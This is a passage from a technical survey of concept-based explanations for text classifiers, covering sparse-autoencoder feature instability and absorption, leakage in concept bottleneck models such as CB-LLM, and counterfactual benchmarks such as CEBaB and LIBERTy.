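Both reconstructions are exact. With A, removing "praise for acting" lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label, while removing "film star" changes nothing. With B, removing "praise for a film star" also lowers the score to −0.5. The explanations "positive because of the acting" and "positive because of a star's performance" therefore both pass the removal test. But someone who saw only the second might wrongly expect the classifier to give a lower score to a review praising an unknown actor. Such a review, with the hidden state (2, 0), also scores +0.7.

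One reply to the instability findings comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, they found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur. If so, different runs find the same space but divide it into features differently. In the example, A and B cover the same plane, and removing the whole plane has the same effect with either dictionary. An explanation could therefore name the group of related features rather than one member, or use only features found in several runs. The first option loses detail, because "something about acting and stars" is stable but does not tell the reader which of the two mattered.

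### General features that fail to activate

Dictionary B also illustrates a systematic problem. It needs only one active feature for the review, while A needs two, and a sparse autoencoder's training rewards using fewer. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the result feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the direction of a more general one, and the general feature stops activating where the specific one does.

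One study tested sparse-autoencoder features on spelling, where the right answer is never in doubt. One Gemma Scope feature is active on most words that begin with S and identifies them with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", but a second feature, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The second feature's direction has only about a fifth of the first's similarity to a probe for initial S. However, it is about five times as active on "short" as the first feature typically is on the words it detects, so it adds a similar amount of information about the letter.

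The model also uses the first-letter information in the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When they took the initial-S component out of that feature's direction and repeated the removal, the effect disappeared.

In simulations with known features, an autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another, as the word "short" occurs only with the feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They measured it only for first letters, so their results do not show how often it affects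 sentiment concepts. But sentiment concepts have the same structure, since every text that praises a particular actor's performance also praises acting.

If a "praise for acting" feature is inactive on a review, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignored such praise, because it may have responded through a more specific feature. Removing the inactive feature cannot reveal this, since its activation is already zero, and the conditional label-flip rate excludes texts where the feature is inactive. A probe for acting praise could find the reviews that the feature missed, and one could then check which other features have directions that overlap with the probe's.

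Features can also have gaps for other reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. "Mentions of living rooms in English" would therefore describe the feature more accurately than the more natural name, "mentions of living rooms".

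### Readable features in an untrained network

Features also depend on the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. To score each feature automatically, they had a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict which marked words in other texts would activate it.

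For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network therefore yields readable features as long as each token has the same vector each time it occurs. One explanation they consider is that the network preserves structure already present in its input.

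Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores cannot show that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one.

An explanation of a positive label might list a feature named "the word 'superb'". Even if the name is accurate, a network that has learned nothing about sentiment could contain the same feature. The feature shows that the word is in the review, which the reader can already see, but not whether the word influenced the label. A feature that combines many ways of praising a performance would be more informative, and researchers can check whether it reflects training by repeating the extraction on a copy of the classifier with random weights.

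In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. They either fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones in automatic readability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and in predicting concepts such as sentiment from a single feature (0.69 compared with 0.72). They also matched fully trained ones at editing facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language spoken there (0.73 compared with 0.72).

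The editing result came from the version whose directions could change during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. Completely fixed random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. The single-feature predictions are harder to defend, because fixed random directions matched the trained ones at some settings. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so it is especially risky to pick the feature that best predicts "positive" and present it as the reason for the label.

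Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in frequency, four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, which uses the top-k rule, recovered 43%. The team presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

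### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Some researchers defend sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery, as in the 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on praise for acting can label examples and train a probe, which will usually detect the concept better than a sparse-autoencoder feature does. When no one has a concept in mind to label, a list of active features can suggest one.

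Kantamneni and colleagues found several such surprises. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn that shortcut, and few people would have thought to test for it.

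In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, another feature activated on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go". Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, this single feature matched the majority vote more often than a logistic regression on the hidden states did.

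However, Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced both discoveries without an autoencoder. They ran their ordinary probe for machine-written text over millions of tokens from other sources and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They also found mislabelled sentences using logistic regression. The autoencoder's advantage is partly convenience, because public tools already describe its features. It can also separate influences that a single probe combines.

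A feature's automatic description needs checking even when the feature predicts a label almost perfectly. One feature could identify each of three news categories with an AUC of about 0.99, but its description was "sections of text related to mathematical or programming notation". Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the feature's success to differences in text length, so an explanation that gave the description as the reason for a news label would be wrong.

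Unstable features are less of a problem for discovering a classifier's shortcuts than for explaining its decisions. A shortcut found in only one autoencoder training run is still real if a separate test confirms it, and more runs may reveal others. But the list of shortcuts found this way is never complete, so the classifier may still use one that isn't on it.

Most of this evidence comes from general language models. In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues studied smaller models fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. They report that autoencoders produced meaningful concepts for these classifiers, but that critical challenges remain before such explanations are useful in security work.

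## Classifiers forced to decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives a text one score for each named concept, and a final layer computes the label from those scores alone. The concepts are part of the model from the start, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to look for concepts in a model that learned its task without them. Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020 for images with human concept labels, and researchers have since adapted them to text.

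The final layer is usually linear, so each concept contributes its score times its weight to the decision. The table shows how a bottleneck model might compute the positive-minus-negative score for an invented restaurant review: "Not cheap, but the food is delicious, the staff are friendly and it's worth every penny."

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
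| Delicious food | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Friendly staff | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Overpriced | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant | | | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.3 | +0.7 |

The label is "negative" because of the high score for "overpriced". If a person reading the review sees that this score is too high and lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5, the total rises to +0.7 and the label changes to "positive". The calculation uses only named concepts, whereas the hidden states rebuilt by earlier methods left a remainder that no named concept covered.

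### Concepts without human labels

Labelling every training text for hundreds of concepts would take people a long time. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called CB-LLM:

1. ChatGPT lists features that are typical of each class, such as "touching and heartfelt moments" for positive film reviews. This produced 208 concepts for film reviews and 476 for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.
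2. A sentence encoder turns each text and each concept name into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the text's provisional score for the concept.
3. A correction step sets all negative scores to zero, along with the scores of all concepts listed for a class other than the text's true one.
4. A language model such as RoBERTa, with a new concept layer on top, learns to produce the corrected scores from the text.
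5. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the concept layer's scores, after setting any negative ones to zero. A penalty keeps most of its weights at or near zero.

Scoring the 560,000 Yelp training reviews took 1.6 hours, whereas labelling 1,000 of them with Llama 3 took about eight hours. The table gives the resulting classifiers' accuracy in per cent. The last row is a baseline modelled on two earlier bottleneck methods and trained on Llama's concept labels for 1,000 texts per dataset.

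| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction step | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Baseline with Llama's concept labels | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

CB-LLM comes within 0.6 points of the ordinary classifier on every dataset and slightly beats it on two. But without the correction step, it does worse than the baseline on three of the four.

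The correction step uses the true label. If a favourable review complains about the price, its target score for "overpriced" is set to zero, because "overpriced" is on the negative list. The same complaint in an unfavourable review keeps its positive score. To reproduce these targets, the concept layer has to predict whether the whole review is favourable, which the final layer is supposed to predict from the concepts. The step may also remove scoring errors, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the label.

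Some of CB-LLM's published explanations seem to result from this. One sentence praises a film as a witty take on change, risk and romance that uses humour to make its points. The concept that contributes most to its positive label is "stellar and diverse ensemble cast", and "stylish and unique costumes" comes third, although the sentence mentions neither. For a complaint that a haircut now costs $32 instead of $25, the top five concepts include "excessive fees" but also "no valet service". These concepts did contribute to the labels, so the explanations are accurate about the final layer but wrong about what the reviews say.

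Sun and colleagues also gave crowdworkers two tasks. In the first, workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the five texts that scored highest on it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline 2.75, but on film reviews both got 3.47. One of the top texts for "clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about a film that treats spit in the eye as inherently funny. In the second task, workers compared the two models' explanations of the same prediction. They preferred CB-LLM's about half the time and the baseline's less than a third of the time.

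The study was probably small. The paper's appendix gives five concepts and five texts per dataset with three workers each, or about 60 judgments per task. However, the appendix describes a comparison with random explanations instead of the baseline. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Switching off a concept gives more direct evidence. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. One of them praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model rated 79% of these reviews as clearly expressing the concept. It did not clearly detect such a complaint in the other 564, although their "overpriced" score had also caused the classifier to label them negative.

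### How a score can carry more than its name

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score contains information about the label that the concept itself does not. It can happen even if the model detects every concept perfectly.

Suppose half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones mention the price, and the same reviews also mention the bill. Neither concept says anything about the label. The model scores "mentions the bill" as exactly 1 or 0. It scores "mentions the price" as 1 or 0 for positive reviews, but as 1.1 or 0.1 for negative ones. With a cut-off at 0.5, both concepts are always right. Now let the final layer compute

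10 × (bill score) − 10 × (price score) + 0.5.

Every positive review gets +0.5 and every negative one gets −0.5, so the classifier is always correct. It gets the label from the extra 0.1. If a person corrects a negative review's price score from 1.1 to its true value of 1, the total becomes +0.5 and the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example.

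Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage for one concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the model's score and y the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything about the text, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing c or ĉ reduces it. In the example, the true price concept reduces it by nothing and the score removes it entirely, so the leakage is 1. A similar formula measures how much a concept's score reveals about the other concepts, beyond their real correlation.

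There are other tests:

- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the true concept values. In the example, this is 100% against 50%. A model can leak without exceeding the limit, so only a positive result is informative.
- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept values so that they no longer describe the inputs. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. An image classifier built without human concept labels leaked strongly in this test.
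- Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision, also for images. "No valet service" in the haircut review would be an example from text.
- Researchers can replace the model's scores with the true values, as in a correction by hand. If accuracy falls, the model was using something that the correction destroyed.

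### Leakage in text classifiers

An early warning sign is that a model predicts labels well but detects its concepts badly. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CB-LLM on film synopses, with BERT as the language model. It identified the genre with 91.4% accuracy, close to an ordinary BERT classifier's 91.7%, but its F1 for detecting the concepts was only 29.8 out of 100. On AG News, its accuracy was 90.0% and its concept F1 was 56.0. Part of the low F1 may come from converting CB-LLM's numerical scores into yes-or-no answers for the comparison.

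Moreau and colleagues measured leakage directly. The table gives their results on AG News with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6 | |
| Similarity-based concept scores, partly modelled on CB-LLM | 91.0 | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM, the method of Bhan and colleagues | 91.0 | 0.244 |
| Concept and label layers trained independently | 86.6 | 0.028 |
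| Leakage penalty and flexible final layer | 90.6 | 0.005 |

The two bottlenecks that beat the ordinary classifier also leak the most. On DBpedia, their leakage was even higher, at 0.383 and 0.448.

Moreau and colleagues illustrate leakage with the concept "athletic performance" in a dataset of news articles with photographs. Early in training, the concept's scores were highest for sports articles, as they should be. But scores also differed clearly between articles about food, music and technology, though none of these subjects has much to do with athletics. The final layer could use those differences to tell food from music. By the end of training with the leakage penalty, the scores for the three subjects were nearly the same.

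They also replaced predicted scores with reference values on this dataset. Accuracy rose steadily only for the model with the leakage penalty, and it fell for CT-CBM. On text alone, however, Bhan and colleagues had found that correcting four concepts raised CT-CBM's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres and from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News. The two experiments used different data, language models and concept labels. The effect of correcting concepts by hand therefore has to be tested for each classifier, even when the method is the same.

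### Closing the leak

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The concept layer learns only from concept labels, and the final layer learns only from true concept values, so the final layer cannot learn to use the extra 0.1. On AG News, this lowered accuracy by four points. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) contrasts independent training with two other methods from the original work. In sequential training, the final layer learns from the finished concept layer's scores, as in CB-LLM. In joint training, both layers learn together. With either method, the final layer can learn to use any information in the scores.

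Moreau and colleagues instead trained jointly and penalised any difference between the label information in the concept scores and that in the concept labels. On the news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. They also replaced each weight in the final layer with a curve, so that a concept's contribution can level off at high scores, though the contributions still add up to the total. A more flexible final layer relies less on extra information in the scores, and this change alone reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145.

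An ordinary concept bottleneck only requires that the concept can be predicted from the score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a "minimal" version that makes the model predict the score from the concept, which discourages the score from containing anything else.

Leakage can also occur when a concept is missing, because the model may encode the missing information in its other concepts. In a medical study, *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), sequential and joint training leaked about equally, and adding concepts extracted by a language model reduced leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign when the concepts don't cover the whole task. Such leakage may not harm accuracy, but an explanation would still credit the leaked information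 to the wrong concept.

Longer lists are harder to read, so other researchers look for a small set of concepts that is good enough. CT-CBM needed 12 concepts on AG News. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the current errors, and uses fewer concepts for texts it can classify easily. A short list does not prevent leakage, as CT-CBM's score of 0.244 shows.

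Remedies that compare scores with concept labels all depend on the quality of those labels, which came from language models in these text experiments. If the reference labels were CB-LLM's corrected targets, they would already contain the class label, and the formula would give a leakage value near zero.

### Adjectives for hate speech, and a path around them

A bottleneck can also take its concept scores directly from a large language model. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate speech). Social scientists helped choose a list of adjectives, such as "degrading" and "conciliatory". For each adjective, the classifier prompts Llama to judge whether the word describes the text. The score is the probability that Llama's response begins with "yes".

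In the final part, a gate multiplies each adjective's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the scores, and a small neural network, rather than a linear layer, then computes the label. The explanations list the adjectives with the highest scores after the gate. But the network may ignore a high score or use it only in combination with others, so these lists, unlike the restaurant table, do not show contributions to the label. Shuffling one adjective's scores across the test texts usually had almost no effect on the macro F1, probably because many adjectives overlap. The exception was "insulting" in a German dataset, where shuffling lowered the macro F1 by 0.037.

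The classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.685 over five datasets. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues joined the gated adjective scores to the text encoding of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, the average rose to 0.696. The joined version did better on only two datasets, and most of the gain came from one with seven categories of reply, where the score rose from 0.630 to 0.714.

Joining the concept scores and the text encoding lets information affect the label without passing through the named concepts. XLM-RoBERTa's encoding consists of hundreds of unnamed numbers that can carry any information in the text, including what the adjectives miss. Suppose the encoding adds +0.5 to the restaurant review's original score of −0.3, which is the sum of the named concepts' contributions and the constant. The total is then +0.2, and the label is "positive". Correcting a concept by hand also becomes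 less reliable, because the encoding still contains the model's original interpretation of the text.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of such a path in a version of CB-LLM that generates text and has unnamed units alongside the named concepts. They set one concept, such as "sport", to a high value and checked whether the generated text belonged to that class. For the DBpedia categories, it did 21% of the time. When they trained the unnamed units to contain no information about the concepts, the rate rose to 76%.

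Bhan and colleagues add a side path during training, hoping it will absorb information that would otherwise leak into the concepts, and remove the path afterward. The finished classifier decides through its concepts alone, but the leakage measured on AG News suggests that much of the extra information entered the scores anyway.

### From the text to the scores

When a linear final layer computes the label from the concept scores alone, the explanation of that step is faithful by construction, because the listed contributions are the calculation that produced the label. The step from the text to the concept scores has no such guarantee. A whole language model computes the scores in CB-LLM, and Llama computes them in the hate-speech classifier. A reader who sees "Overpriced: 1.5" can't tell which words produced the score, or whether they have anything to do with the price.

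In the hate-speech classifier, an adjective's score can be only loosely related to the adjective's meaning. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added each adjective's definition to the question for Llama, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.6 on the two datasets they checked. The top ten adjectives for one abusive reply included "sexist", which described the comment that the reply was answering. In a small study, 15 of the researchers' colleagues saw each text's predicted class and five most relevant adjectives. They rated 42% of the adjectives as relevant, 30% as possibly relevant and 28% as irrelevant.

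Explaining a score requires the same tools as explaining an ordinary classifier's label. Bhan and colleagues use integrated gradients to link words to concepts. In one of their examples, a program changed "stock" to "man" in a business article, and their classifier relabelled the article as sport. In the concept layer, the leading concept changed from financial terms to "acronyms/initials", which makes the mistake visible but doesn't show why the model made it.

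Like other models with built-in latent variables, a bottleneck model is a new classifier and cannot explain an existing one. On film reviews, CB-LLM has an error rate of 5.9% and the ordinary RoBERTa classifier 5.4%, so they could disagree on up to 11.3% of the reviews if they never make the same mistake. Even where they agree, the ordinary classifier may have used information that CB-LLM's 208 concepts don't cover. An organisation that wants bottleneck explanations for its decisions therefore has to make those decisions with the bottleneck model.

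## Checking concept explanations against edited texts

Researchers can also test a concept explanation by rewriting a review so that one concept changes, then comparing the classifier's outputs on the two versions. Unlike ablation inside the model, this method doesn't require access to the classifier's hidden states, and every hidden state the classifier computes comes from a readable text.

### The effect of a concept on one prediction

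Let x be a text and x′ the same text with one concept changed. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels, the individual causal concept effect is

f(x′) − f(x).

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier gives this review probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for one to five stars. When "and friendly waiter" replaces "but rude waiter", the probabilities become 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The effect of the change in service is the difference, (0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, +0.5), and the average predicted rating rises from 3.6 to 4.5 stars.

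Deleting the waiter from the review would have a different effect from making him friendly, so a description of the effect of service is incomplete unless it gives both the old and new values of that concept.

Strictly speaking, x′ should be the review the same customer would have written if the waiter had been friendly and nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe that review, so researchers have to approximate it.

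### CEBaB: reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to describe the food, service, ambience or noise as good or bad, or to leave it out, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text for the four aspects and gave it one to five stars.

Changing the food from bad to good in a review raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT by 1.90. The same change to service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42, about 45% more. A faithful explanation of BERT should reflect the 1.42-star effect of service on its predictions.

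To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues give it the original review and have it estimate the effect of a change. They use three metrics to compare this estimate with the effect measured on the rewritten review. The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors, the cosine distance compares only their directions, and the size difference compares only their lengths. If a method estimates (0, 0, −0.1, −0.2, +0.3) for the friendly waiter, these errors are 0.24, 0.04 and 0.21, so the estimate has nearly the right direction but is too small.

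The table gives the average errors for BERT as a five-star classifier. Lower is better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts one random list of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx (baseline) | Runs the classifier on a different review that has the desired aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with the old and new values | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
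| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept's directions, as in amnesic probing | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to forget the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a small shift in the concept's direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for concept directions | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

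Only S-Learner clearly beat the baseline, and only on L2 distance. INLP's small leads on L2 and cosine distance are within the variation between training runs, and on GPT-2 its cosine distance was 1.00, no better than chance. No method beat the baseline on size.

The baseline was weak. A method that always predicts no effect has an L2 error equal to the average length of the true effects. TCAV's three scores suggest that its estimates were close to zero and that this average length is about 0.8, so on L2 the baseline did about as well as always predicting no effect. A single matched review differs from the original in many ways, which adds noise to each estimate.

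The comparison also favoured Approx and S-Learner, which were given the change to estimate and used predicted labels for all four aspects. The four methods that work with hidden states or concept directions had neither. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, which is a poor substitute for the effect of changing it from bad to good.

### What came after CEBaB

CEBaB's classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, all designs from 2019 or earlier. Later explanation methods soon beat the scores it reported. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trained a copy of each classifier to predict how the original would respond to a rewritten review. On BERT, this reduced the L2 error to 0.45, against 0.74 for the best earlier method. The copy learned from human rewrites that the earlier methods had not used,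 but adding the same rewrites to S-Learner's training data lowered S-Learner's error only to 0.73.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews. When the prompt included examples, the error averaged 0.30 over five classifiers and the three distances, compared with 0.58 for Approx. A matching method trained on ChatGPT's rewrites scored 0.52. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating rewrites with ChatGPT. Using ten matches instead of one reduced the errors of every matching method; for Approx on BERT, the L2 error fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

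Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness, which says that if an explanation ranks one concept change above another, the higher-ranked change must have the larger true effect. They proved that methods using only observed texts can fail this requirement because of a hidden common cause. Suppose expensive restaurants tend to have both good food and quiet rooms, and a classifier responds only to the food. Reviews that mention quiet rooms will get higher scores on average, although changing what a review says about noise would not affect its score. They also proved that approximate counterfactuals always meet the requirement, but the proof assumes that the approximations produce the right output on average, which a language model's rewrites may not do.

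### LIBERTy: texts from known equations

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a procedure in which every cause is known. For each dataset, they wrote a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. They produce a pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw the noise and compute all the concepts. Choose a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template (an outline of the text).
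2. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, the persona and the template. It always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.
3. Change one concept. Keep the noise, persona and template, and recompute every concept that depends on the changed one.
4. Have GPT-4o write a second text from the new values.

The second text is called a structural counterfactual. In the equations for job applications, education is

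E = 0.4 × (R + A + G) + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). R, A and G are number codes for race, age group and gender. A Hispanic woman in the middle age group has R = 1, A = 1 and G = 0. If the noise is 0.35, the sum is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male (G = 1) raises the sum to 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If the noise in the other equations has its average value, nothing else changes.

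The new text therefore describes a man with a master's degree, so the measured "effect of gender" includes the effect of the degree. This is a total effect, and measuring the direct effect would require holding education fixed.

| Dataset | Text | Labels | Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal, physical | Seven, including gender, race and department | 1,317 |
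| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | Eight, including race, education and work experience | 998 |

The texts average 311 to 351 words. Toker and colleagues adapted the equations for workplace violence from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In disease detection, the label causes the symptoms, so changing a fever caused by influenza doesn't change the disease.

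Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model on texts from the same equations, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o to classify the texts without fine-tuning. None of the five is a current leading model.

### Scoring the order of effects

LIBERTy's error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances. Toker and colleagues also turned order-faithfulness into a score that suits methods whose importance values are not on the same scale as probabilities.

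The table shows two possible changes to one personal statement, their invented effects on the probabilities of the three labels, and an explanation's scores for them.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of more work experience | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| True effect of changing gender | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| True difference | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
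| Explanation's score for experience | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| Explanation's score for gender | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Explanation's difference | −2 | +1 | +1 |

The signs of the two differences agree for two of the three labels, so the score is 0.67. The published scores average this score over texts and pairs of changes. Guessing signs at random would give 0.5, but a method can score lower if it often estimates the same effect for both changes, because a difference of zero has no sign to match.

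### Generated and matched texts compared with hidden states

The next table groups the methods by what they use. The last three columns cover only disease detection with the three fine-tuned models, because Toker and colleagues tested the hidden-state methods on single texts only in that setting. Each value in those columns is an average of the published figures for the three models. Global order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that a method ranks in the right order for the whole dataset.

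| Method | Error, all | Order, all | Error, disease | Order, disease | Global order, disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated texts** | | | | | |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| **Matched texts** | | | | | |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
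| Same predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| General sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| **Hidden states of the explained model** | | | | | |
| LEACE | | | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | | | | | 0.33 |

The best matching method compares texts by their hidden states in a separate DeBERTa encoder, so it can also explain GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public. Its order-faithfulness is highest, at 0.88, when the classifier being explained is a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o it is 0.70, slightly above the 0.68 for matching on predicted concept probabilities.

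LEACE erases the linear information about a symptom from the hidden states. It did about as well as Gemini's rewrites on single texts and better at ranking symptoms overall. Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP only as a global method, and in all three datasets it did worse than a random ranking would on average.

These results are weak evidence against hidden-state methods in general. ConceptSHAP used concept directions from TCAV instead of learning its own. According to the paper's appendix, the LEACE erasure was computed from the last layer's hidden states but applied at the embedding layer, where the same information may lie in other directions. If the code does this, the low scores may reflect the set-up more than the method. The benchmark also leaves out sparse autoencoders and LACOAT's clusters.

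### Why rewriting fell from first to last

Language-model rewriting easily beat matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that methods could score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. People and language models both make small changes to a short review, so their versions resemble each other whether or not they show how a real change in the restaurant would have altered the review.

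Another reason is that Gemini had no information about how strongly gender affects education in LIBERTy's equations, while the matching methods searched texts produced by those equations. Toker and colleagues told Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which might change as a consequence. They describe this prompt as the best of four, but it came third in their comparison. Its order-faithfulness was 0.54, against 0.58 for the best prompt, a gap too small to explain why Gemini did worse than the matching methods.

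Missing knowledge of the equations cannot be the whole explanation either. In disease detection, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, so most changes require no adjustment to other symptoms. Yet Gemini's rewrites did worst there, with an order-faithfulness of 0.36 across all five models and 0.10 for Llama. The 0.10 score suggests many ties, perhaps because small edits often left Llama's output unchanged.

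### Are proprietary models less sensitive to race, gender and age?

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly each classifier reacts to a concept. Their sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last column below gives the corresponding change in the true label under the equations.

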